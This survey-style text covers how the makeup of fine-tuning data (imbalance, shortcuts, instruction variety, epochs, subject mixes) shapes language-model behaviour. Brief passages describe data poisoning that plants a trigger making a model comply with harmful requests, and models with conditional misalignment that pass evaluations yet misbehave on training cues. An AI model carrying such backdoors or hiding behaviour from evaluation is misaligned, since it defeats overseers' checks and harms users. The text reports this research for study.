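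That loss came with a stronger lean towards "negative" on IMDB, where the first model already leaned that way. The loss would otherwise be surprising, because half of the IMDB reviews are negative and a model without a lean towards "positive" should do well on them. A default learned from 81% positive reviews can't explain why the first model leaned towards "negative".

The researchers suggest that review length explains this. Negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones, so the models may have learned that long reviews are negative, while positive and negative IMDB reviews have similar lengths. Bayes' rule then accounts for the whole pattern. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the length of a typical IMDB review counts as 5-to-1 evidence for "negative". With four positive training reviews for every negative one, the odds of "negative" are $5\times\tfrac14=1.25$, a probability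 of 56%. With equal numbers, the odds are 5, a probability of 83%. On this account, the original skew toward positive reviews partly offset the misleading length cue, and balancing the labels removed that offset. Nobody has tested the explanation by balancing the labels within each length, but it shows how balancing one property of a dataset can make a model worse.

### Shortcuts

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with an especially strong shortcut. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in or who directed a film, and gave each type of fact its own sentence structure, so the data had the skew described earlier, in which every subject comes with its own form of request. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, and tested whether the models could still complete one type of fact when it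 was written in the sentence structure of another.

| Model size | Usual structure | Structure from another type | Usual structure, opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced key words with antonyms. The models nearly always gave the trained answer, even though the sentence no longer called for it. Larger models were no better on either test, but accuracy on paraphrases rose from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest.

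In one of the paper's examples, a model still answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In the controlled experiment, however, models gave the trained answer to random words in the right grammatical order only 13% to 24% of the time. The models were relying on structure together with some plausible wording.

Shaib and colleagues chose the dataset to encourage the shortcut, and no real collection pairs subject and structure so perfectly. They also tested existing models for the problem, using tasks from FLAN, an older instruction-tuning collection made largely from templates. On a sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% with reworded versions of the task's own templates and 48% with templates borrowed from other tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the newer Llama 4 Maverick dropped only from 84% to 81%. Training on more varied data may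 have made that model less reliant on the shortcut, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Gaps

When a dataset has few or no examples of some kind of request, the model has to answer from what it learned elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland propose that this explains why a fine-tuned model may hallucinate by answering question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B. This error depends on which familiar question is closest, unlike a default, which would favour the same answer everywhere.

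Image classification makes it easier to control how similar the classes are. In *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026), Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on sets of ten common and ten rare classes. For photographs of food, the common dishes had up to 750 images each and the rare ones had five. Accuracy on common classes soon approached 100%, but accuracy on rare classes fell below its level before fine-tuning. It fell furthest when the rare classes had the fewest examples. When the ratio of common to rare examples was fixed, accuracy on rare classes fell more if they looked more like the common ones.

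This result is consistent with a gap in the model's knowledge, which makes it fall back on the nearest familiar class. A shifted default would produce much the same result. A photograph of a rare dish that resembles a common one provides only weak evidence of which dish it shows, and by Bayes' rule, having 750 images of the common dish and five of the rare one multiplies the odds by 150 in favour of the common dish. The experiment can't fully separate the two mechanisms, and they probably work together.

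The models had retained their knowledge of the rare classes. Ben Baruch and colleagues fine-tuned each model with a prompt that described the classes, then tested it with that prompt and with others, most of which described the classes differently.

| Images | Rare classes found, training prompt | Rare classes found, other prompts | Change for common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 65.7% | 71.7% | −0.2 points |
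| Birds | 40.8% | 46.3% | −6.6 points |
| Aircraft | 35.5% | 41.0% | −3.6 points |
| Dogs | 57.0% | 59.5% | −4.7 points |

Changing the prompt recovered part of the loss without retraining. For birds and dogs, common classes lost slightly more than rare classes gained, so the method helps only if rare classes matter more. Switching between prompts that only listed the class names changed results by −4.1 to +0.2 points, so new wording alone was not enough.

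To find out why, the researchers split the model's computation into the part that the original model would have done and the part that fine-tuning added. The model usually relied more on the added part when given the training prompt. When the researchers removed the added part, the model found 89% of the rare dishes and 78% of the rare aircraft. This recovery is unsurprising, because doing so largely restores the original model. But switching prompts also stopped helping, which suggests that the bias was partly tied to the training prompt.

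### Traces on unrelated text

Other effects of training appear even when a prompt is unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models, 20 of them their own, that had been fine-tuned narrowly, for example to believe a false fact about baking or to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and compared their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They then averaged the differences across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

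These averages revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers translated them into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to that subject, depending on the model. Adding the average difference to a model's activations at higher strength made the model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent given this information and five exchanges with the models identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

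Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking slightly more likely in every context. They tested this on three models by replacing the trace component of the activations with its values from before fine-tuning. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two. In the third, a small Gemma model, fine-tuning had changed so much that replacing almost any component did some harm.

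If uniform data cause the trace, adding other data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. At 1:2, amplifying the remaining trace barely pulled the models' writing towards the training subject, although some related words were still detectable in Qwen3 1.7B. The added texts also made the models learn the false fact less well. This effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest addition both removed the trace and weakened learning. It was much smaller in the other two models.

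These are extreme cases, with tens of thousands of documents on a single point. Ordinary chat tuning on broad data left little or no trace. So a moderately skewed instruction set probably won't affect how the model processes all text this strongly, though a final stage of training on one narrow subject might.

### What ties a habit to its prompt

Some learned habits appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue, and others appear everywhere. Much depends on whether the training data include similar prompts without the cue. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show this with a peculiar experiment. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. This gave 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on these lists never made it answer ordinary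 questions in German. (Traits can pass between copies of the same model through unrelated text, a phenomenon called subliminal learning, but here the lists alone did nothing.)

The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This made the model start answering in German when a question mentioned Michael, which it did 72% of the time. It never answered in German when the question didn't mention him.

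Their explanation is that every one of the first 5,000 prompts contains both a number task and the name, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training attributes it mostly to the task, the larger feature, and an ordinary question doesn't contain the task. The added lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model makes this precise. The fraction of the habit that appears when an ordinary question contains the cue is

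$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples with the cue, $n_c$ is the number without it, and $q$ measures how closely the two groups match apart from the cue. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent resistance to attributing the habit to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and with $n_p=5{,}000$ and $q=1$, the fraction is 3% without added examples and 76% with 100,000 of them. If the added examples are unrelated ($q=0$), it stays at 3%. In the real experiment, replacing the added lists with general instructions from Alpaca brought the German back down to zero.

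The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained models to use obsolete 19th-century names for birds when answering a user called Michael, and current names when answering other users. When trained only on 600 examples with obsolete names, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. When they added 20,000 examples with current names, it did so in 72%. The AI judge that scored these answers was lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

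Without such contrast, an obvious habit can spread. In another of their experiments, training on risky financial advice made a model behave badly on every kind of prompt. When the researchers put a cue in those examples and mixed in general instruction data, the bad behaviour appeared only with the cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise found that mixing harmless data with harmful data can hide the resulting behaviour. The models passed typical evaluations but misbehaved when prompts contained cues from training. Mixing also weakened the trace that Minder and colleagues found on random web text, but that doesn't rule out a habit that appears only on prompts resembling the training data.

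Ordinary instruction data contain many accidental cues like this. Suppose one vendor writes all the medical prompts in a collection and always ends its responses with a long disclaimer, while other vendors never do. The model learns from this contrast to add disclaimers specifically to medical answers, and a test on general questions would not detect this habit.

### Whether the share or the number matters

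The Bayes example depends only on shares. Eight hundred "yes" answers and 200 "no" answers give the same default as 8,000 and 2,000, provided the model learns both sets well. In other experiments, the absolute number mattered more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on data with planted examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and changing the amount of clean data had little effect.

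Gu, Lyu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the data, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. More repetition did not help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

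Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Until the biographies are common enough, a small model lowers its loss more by using its parameters for web text. This threshold falls as models grow, so a small model may learn nothing about the biographies from a mix that works for a large one.

These findings could be explained if shares matter when examples compete. "Yes" and "no" answers compete as responses to the same kinds of prompt, and in a small model biographies compete with web text for capacity. A planted trigger has little competition, because clean examples do not contain it and so do little to change what the model has learned about it. Adding clean data also doesn't reduce how often the model sees each planted example in one epoch. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and no single study has tested it.

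Both the number and the share of Michael's lists mattered in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of Michael's lists before it learned to answer Michael in German. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the tendency was strongest when 30% of them were Michael's and absent when all or none were. Gemma 3 4B, a second model in the study, never learned the tendency when the researchers trained it with plain gradient descent instead of a variant of Adam.

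### An uneven start that made later training more selective

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, describe a case where temporary imbalance helped. They trained tiny two-layer models on two conflicting tasks, copying either the first or the last symbol of a string. The model had to infer from examples in the prompt which task applied. The balanced condition gave the two tasks equal shares throughout training, while the imbalanced condition began at 90:10 and moved steadily to 50:50.

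All 100 models with the imbalanced start learned to solve new examples of both tasks. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models did, and most of the others apparently memorized their training data. The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one of the tasks. Those with the imbalanced start mostly kept doing the other task, while the balanced ones also refused it early in this training.

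The difference came from how the models had organized the tasks internally. Disabling the second layer's attention block in a balanced model cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In models with the imbalanced start, it cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2% but left accuracy on copying the last symbol at 99%. The two tasks used largely separate parts of these models, so training on one interfered less with the other. How much prompts share parameters therefore depends partly on earlier training.

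The imbalanced models also saw more of one task overall, about 70% of their training examples, so the order of the examples was not the only difference. A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of order. The researchers taught models an artificial language in which some sentences broke its rules. The share of rule-breaking sentences either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80%, so the total was nearly the same. After further training on only correct sentences, both groups made almost no violations when writing freely. On prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models that had started with mostly correct sentences were less likely to break it. Both experiments used toy tasks and very small models, and in both the imbalance came before fine-tuning, so they provide little support for leaving an instruction set skewed.

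## More distinct instructions or more repetition of the same ones

With a fixed training budget, a developer has to choose between variety and repetition. If a dataset contains $K$ kinds of instruction with $n$ distinct examples of each on average, and training makes $E$ passes over it, the model processes

$$B = K\times n\times E$$

examples in total. When $B$ is fixed, raising one of the three numbers means lowering another. A budget of 50,000 could pay for 50,000 examples once or 1,000 examples fifty times, and those 1,000 could cover ten kinds of instruction or several hundred. Studies that seem to disagree about repetition have mostly traded different pairs of these numbers.

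Extra epochs repeat every example equally, so each kind of prompt keeps its share of the training data, while duplicating only some examples can change the shares. After ten epochs over set A, for example, each of its ten subjects still makes up 10% of the training examples. If a developer instead copies the 100 prompts on one subject until there are 1,000, that subject's share rises to 53% and the effective number of subjects falls from 10 to 5.7.

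### Hundreds of rules before a model generalizes

The clearest evidence for variety comes from an artificial task that gives researchers full control over the data. In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) had models replace letters in a string as a stand-in for following an instruction. Each example contains a rule and a string. With the rule "iss → art", the model must replace the first "iss", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". A string without "iss", such as "canada", stays the same.

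The main experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers generated one million examples, dividing them equally among a chosen number of rules. Every string contained the letters to be replaced.
2. They trained a small GPT-2 model with six layers on these examples. It started from random parameters, so it had no earlier knowledge of the task.
3. They tested it on 100,000 examples whose rules had not appeared in training.
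4. They repeated this with different numbers of rules, always keeping the total at one million examples.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never managed to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), the first version of this work, places the abrupt change at around 400 rules in one passage and 500 in another.

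A plausible explanation is that a model can learn a few hundred rules separately, but beyond that the general procedure becomes easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of their own. The threshold is also specific to this task and this tiny model, so it doesn't show how many kinds of instruction a chat assistant needs.

The researchers then added strings to which the rule did not apply, and these made up 10% to 50% of the data. Models trained on few rules now returned every string unchanged, which is the kind of shifted default described in the previous section. With 100 rules and 10% unchanged strings, copying the input is the right answer about 11 times as often as applying any particular rule. Once the training data contained about 400 rules, the models handled both cases, and the proportion of unchanged strings made little difference. In this task, more variety removed the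 bias even though the balance stayed the same.

The experiment compares many rules with few examples each to few rules with many examples each. It provides no evidence against repeating data, because all these models trained for 50 epochs and so saw the same examples many times.

### What happens when some rules are much more common

Real instruction sets never divide their examples equally. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, kept the million examples but let some rules have far more of them than others, following the power law

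$$f(x)=\alpha x^{\alpha-1},\qquad 0<x\le 1 .$$

Here $x$ is a rule's position in the ranking from most to least common. Accuracy on new rules dropped steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules once the shares became uneven enough, at around $\alpha=0.2$. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules were barely affected.

The text is inconsistent about where the drop occurs. It reports the drop when $\alpha$ is "larger than 0.2" but explains it by what happens when $\alpha$ "falls below 0.2". Under the formula, all rules are equally common at $\alpha=1$, and nearly all the examples go to a few rules as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so the drop must occur at values below about 0.2.

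Zhang and colleagues explain it as a fall in the number of rules that the model effectively trains on. They reason that rules with a share below 0.1% hardly count and that fewer than 500 remain above it. That count can't be the whole explanation, because under this formula most of the 1,000 rules fall below 0.1% as soon as the shares are even slightly uneven. The entropy-based effective number is more informative. Dividing the range of $x$ into equal slices, one per rule, gives these values:

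| $\alpha$ | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules | 100,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 743 | 7,380 | 73,600 |
| 0.2 | 167 | 1,340 | 11,600 |

At $\alpha=0.2$, the most common of 1,000 rules accounts for a quarter of all examples, and the effective number of rules is well below the 300 at which models trained on equal shares failed. With 10,000 rules and the same skew, the effective number is still above 1,000. The match is only approximate, since the effective number for the set of 1,000 rules already drops below 300 at $\alpha\approx0.27$.

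The dataset still covered all 1,000 rules, and even the rarest had about 200 examples, far more than the ten per rule that were enough in a set with 100,000 equally common rules. So a dataset can include a reasonable number of examples of every kind of instruction and still have the same effect as a much less varied one.

### Many rules of one type

Set C showed that a count of subjects can miss sameness of form. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with counting rules. They restricted both parts of each rule to strings with a regular structure, of three types:

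- repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc"
- a repeated sequence, such as "abcabc"
- a sequence followed by its mirror image, such as "abccbaabc".

Models trained on many rules of a single type could apply new rules with the same structure, but their accuracy on less regular rules was zero. Mixing repeated letters with repeated sequences did not help. Models trained on a mix of all three types still failed with 500 rules, but with 5,000 they could apply less regular rules and rules with no structure with high accuracy. Stricter structure in the training rules made generalizing to less regular rules harder.

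Oddly, two types gave no benefit and three gave a large one. The models could perhaps learn two structures as separate cases but not three, although the experiment doesn't test this. The number of distinct instructions was a poor guide on its own, because 5,000 rules of one type helped less than the same number spread over three.

Variety in the strings mattered as well as variety in the rules. In another test, the letters to be replaced could occur up to 20 times in a string, and the model had to change only the first occurrence. With 1,000 rules, models reached 41% accuracy if the letters had always occurred once in training, and 94% if the number had varied between 1 and 20. With 500 rules, models trained on varied strings reached 62%, while those trained on a fixed number of occurrences scored between 0% and 7%. More varied strings thus reduced the number of rules a model needed, but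 they didn't help with fewer than 500 rules, and with 200 every model scored zero.

### From letter strings to language models

A pretrained language model can already replace letters in a string, so the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a harder replacement task. The model had to replace one word in a sentence with another and then encode the new word with a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. In 40% of the 40,000 training sentences, the word to be replaced was missing, and the correct answer was to leave the sentence unchanged.

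With few distinct instructions, the model solved only the cases that needed no change. More instructions enabled it to replace and encode words correctly. At 9,000 instructions, the researchers cut the data to half in two ways. Sampling evenly across instructions did no harm, but uneven sampling lowered accuracy on new ones. A further test found that uneven shares mattered less as the number of instructions grew, just as with the small GPT-2 models. The pattern therefore does not depend on starting from random parameters, but the task remains very artificial. (*ONLY-IF* also fine-tunes code models and general assistants on more varied mixes, which raises the separate question of which subjects to combine.)

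The best-known comparison for ordinary instructions comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and another on 2,000 examples from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of each model's answers on a scale from 1 to 6. The model trained on Stack Exchange's more varied questions scored significantly higher.

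The two sources differ in more than variety, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. In the paper's main dataset, responses from wikiHow averaged 1,811 tokens and those from Stack Exchange about 525. A model trained only on wikiHow would presumably answer a simple factual question with a long set of instructions, and a grader might mark it down for that even if its training prompts had been varied. So the comparison suggests that training on a single form of request is harmful, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the models comes from that.

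Zhou and colleagues also increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold and found no improvement in the score. They concluded that quantity alone may not help unless the prompts also become more varied. However, the score was a coarse grade from a 2023 model, which could easily miss gains that a difficult mathematics test would detect. LIMA's training also relied on repetition. It ran for 15 epochs, and the researchers picked versions of the model by hand from between the fifth and tenth, because the answers improved even as loss on held-out text got worse.

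### When more epochs beat more examples

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) directly tested the tradeoff between distinct examples and epochs in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their examples contain a long chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem, often for thousands of tokens, before answering. They trained on random subsets of a collection covering mathematics, code, precise instructions and general conversation. Each update used one example, so the total number of updates was the number of distinct examples times the number of epochs, which they held at 51,200.

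The models were Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, all pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Their scores are averages over two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
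| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200. The gain levelled off once the model had memorized its training data, meaning its top prediction was almost always the next token in the response. The Qwen models got worse after that point, the smaller one sharply. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop training.

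The researchers tried several learning rates for one epoch on 51,200 examples and used the best one for every other run. Any bias from this choice would favour the single epoch, which makes the result more convincing. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the same pattern with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, also trained on long chains of thought. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples clearly beat one epoch on 20,000, with 640 updates in both cases.

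Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers within the 30,000-token limit. Answers that reached the limit usually earned no credit. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. In a breakdown of 792 GPQA answers, the model trained for one epoch on 51,200 examples finished 31% and got 13% of all answers right, while the model trained for 16 epochs on 3,200 examples finished 99% and got 40% right. Among finished answers, the two models had similar accuracy, at 43% and 41%.

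Repetition may also have improved the model's reasoning, because the one-epoch model probably finished mostly the easier questions, and equal accuracy on a harder selection would be an improvement. But a large part of the 27-point gap on GPQA comes from whether the model finishes its long responses. Both runs had the same number of updates, each containing one complete response, so the difference can't come from how many response endings the model was trained on. Training repeatedly on the same responses apparently taught the model to finish its own, and nobody has explained why.

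Two further experiments support the view that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Training on chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, the model scored 29% on GPQA when trained on wrong answers and 23% when trained on correct ones, perhaps because the wrong answers came from harder problems. The quality of the model that wrote the examples also affected the results. When Qwen3-8B wrote them, quadrupling the number of distinct examples from 400 to 1,600, at 16 epochs each, raised the average score from 26% to 36%. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote them, the score stayed at 21%. More distinct examples therefore still helped, as long as they were good and the model trained on them enough times.

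### When more epochs cost something

Repetition looks less attractive in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from the Llama family, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Each run used 5,000 examples of a single commercial task, such as customer support. They measured the loss on held-out examples, a judge's score for the task, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

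Held-out loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs in every combination of model, method and task, then rose until the end of training, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The judge's score still held steady or improved through all eight epochs. IFEval scores fell in about half the combinations, most steeply when the task itself relied heavily on instructions. In the worst reported case, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer support, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

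In the support case, most of this erosion came after the second epoch. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, so it lost 0.05 in the first two epochs and 0.39 in the next six. This doesn't fit the account of O'Neill and colleagues, who say that fine-tuning itself causes most of the erosion and extra epochs only add to it.

The judge's score also needs some caution. A model revised each training response until it passed the customer's evaluation, and the judge applies the same criteria, so a trained model that only memorized the style of those responses would score well. IFEval is a useful check because nobody built the training data to pass it.

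The researchers also compared repetition with fresh data at an equal number of presentations. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 distinct examples lowered the held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it in all 18, by 6%. Even with more data, four epochs always gave a higher loss than the better of one and two. IFEval scores fell between one and four epochs in ten of twelve of these larger runs, though individual scores are noisy because each run used only 50 prompts.

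Part of the damage may come from the learning rate, which was gradually lowered during training in the main runs. In one support run, the researchers held it constant for eight epochs. The loss was about the same as in the matching run with a falling rate, but IFEval was 0.15 instead of 0.39. One run can't establish much, but it means the number of epochs alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

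### Why the results differ

These experiments changed different things, began with different models and tested different abilities.

| Study | Starting model | What the researchers traded | Main test | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Untrained small GPT-2 | Kinds of instruction against examples of each | New rules | More kinds |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Pretrained, no instruction tuning | Distinct examples against epochs | Mathematics and science | More epochs, up to memorization |
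| O'Neill and colleagues | Already good at following instructions | Fresh examples of one task against epochs | Held-out loss | More examples, about two epochs |

In terms of the formula, Zhang and colleagues traded $K$ against $n$ and left $E$ at 50. Kopiczko and colleagues raised $E$ by reducing the number of examples, but they drew their subsets at random from one collection, which roughly preserved the common kinds of examples. Their result therefore supports repeating a varied set of examples, but not replacing a varied set with a narrow one.

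Random subsets can lose rare kinds of request. A kind that makes up one in 1,000 of the collection has about 51 examples among 51,200, but it has a 20% chance of being absent from a random 1,600 examples and a 67% chance of being absent from 400. Testing the model on competition mathematics and science questions would not reveal that the subset lacked, say, examples of how to respond to someone in distress. A developer who wants to train for many epochs on a small set should therefore choose that set for coverage and test the model on the rare kinds separately.

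The two studies disagree less about validation loss than they appear to. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that held-out loss rose with more epochs, even as benchmark scores improved. O'Neill and colleagues found that their judge's score held up while the loss got worse. Loss on unseen responses therefore seems to be a poor guide to the right number of epochs. This is probably because a good answer can be worded in many ways, and a model that has memorized some of them becomes too confident in its own wording. This weakens O'Neill and colleagues' case for fresh data, since their clean comparison of fresh and repeated examples relies on that loss.

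The starting models explain more of the difference. A model without instruction tuning has to learn to produce a complete answer, and repetition taught this well. In the commercial experiments, Qwen3-8B began with an IFEval score of 0.78, so it already had a skill that narrow training could erode. Kopiczko and colleagues checked for forgetting and found less of it after many epochs on 200 examples than after one epoch on a larger set with the same number of updates. But they tested this with MMLU, which measures general knowledge, and scored it by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers. A model could keep its MMLU score while getting much worse at obeying a request for exactly three sentences.

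The two studies had similar maximum training budgets, with 40,000 presentations for eight epochs on 5,000 examples and 51,200 updates for the reasoning models. But the eight-epoch runs where IFEval fell also involved longer training, which might weaken general instruction-following almost as much even with fresh examples of one task. To tell whether repetition caused the fall, one would need IFEval scores for a single pass over 40,000 distinct support examples.

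The choice between more distinct instructions and more repetition may also be less clear-cut at larger budgets. After one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B was still far from having learned its training data. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 used more than two million examples for two epochs. The smaller experiments don't show that a few thousand examples repeated hundreds of times would do better than that.

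None of these studies varied both the number of kinds of instruction and the number of epochs in a modern pretrained model. A model probably needs enough kinds to learn what instructions have in common, and enough passes over the examples to learn the responses properly. For a broad assistant, it makes sense to cover enough kinds first, then add epochs as long as scores on rare kinds and on general instruction-following don't drop.

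### Duplicating some examples and not others

Early studies of pretraining suggested that repeating only part of the data was riskier than repeating all of it. As Charton and Kempe (2024) recount in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating a subset of the data harmed models with up to 800 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four epochs on a whole dataset gave almost the same loss as training on the same amount of unique data.

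Charton and Kempe's experiments provide a counterexample. They trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, showing them 600 million examples drawn from 100 million distinct problems. When 50,000 randomly chosen problems appeared 3,000 times each, making up a quarter of all examples, the models learned 69 of the first 100 divisors, up from 37. On multiplication with remainders, models learned nothing from 600 million problems seen once each, but reached 92% accuracy when 25 million problems appeared 18 times each and another 150 million appeared once.

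Unequal duplication is therefore not harmful in itself. In these experiments, though, the repeated problems were a random sample, so the mix of problems stayed the same. Choosing which problems to repeat, rather than picking them at random, brought no further benefit. The tasks are also arithmetic, with far more examples than any instruction set contains.

Developers now duplicate some pretraining data on purpose. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that extra copies of selected web sources improved results for the RefinedWeb and FineWeb datasets, and that Olmo 3's developers limited repetition within any domain to between four and seven passes. The near-duplicates in an instruction set usually aren't chosen deliberately. In a chat log such as WildChat, bots and popular requests determine which prompts appear most often, so the copies skew the data towards what those users wanted.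 If the repeated examples contain a mistake or an odd habit, each copy gives the model another chance to learn it.

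## How the mix of subjects affects what a model can do

When the dataset's size is fixed, giving mathematics a larger share leaves less room for code, conversation or other languages. Training on one subject can also directly help or harm performance in another. Experiments often fail to separate these two effects, because adding a subject usually makes the dataset larger too.

### Early mixture experiments

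In *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 on every combination of three datasets, using 20,000 examples from each. Alpaca contains general requests, CodeAlpaca contains programming tasks, and P3 contains older research datasets converted into prompts with templates. They measured coding ability with HumanEval, a programming test that runs the model's code, and used GPT-4 to score chat quality out of 100.

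| Training data | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 13.5 | 15.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Code | 16.2 | 17.9 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca + code | 17.5 | 17.1 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca + P3 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Code + P3 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| All three | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

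Training on P3 reduced the larger model's programming score to almost zero. The model probably kept its ability to program, since adding 20,000 code examples to P3 brought the score to 18.2. P3 consists largely of tasks with short answers, such as classification and question answering, so it probably shifted the model's default response away from writing programs. P3 also lowered chat quality in every combination, although on its own it gave the 7B model its best average on six language-understanding benchmarks.

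The best mix for programming was Alpaca and code for the smaller model and all three datasets for the larger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of varied instructions. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so many of these differences are only two or three problems. The mixtures also contained 40,000 or 60,000 examples instead of 20,000, which could explain some of the gains but not the harm from P3.

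In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) also varied the amount of data. They trained LLaMA models on mathematics, code and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. Mathematical ability kept improving with more data, while chat quality improved quickly up to about 1,000 examples and slowly after that.

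They then combined the same fraction of the data from all three subjects. Mixing generally helped when each subject had little data and hurt when each had a lot. For the 7B model, mixing went from helping to hurting somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. Each mixed set added data from the other two subjects to a single-subject set, so some of the benefit at small sizes may come from more training.

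| Model and training | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, a separate model per subject | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 |
| 7B, all subjects mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 |
| 7B, maths and code, then chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 |
| 7B, same order, 1/256 of maths and code kept in the chat stage | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 |
| 33B, a separate model per subject | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
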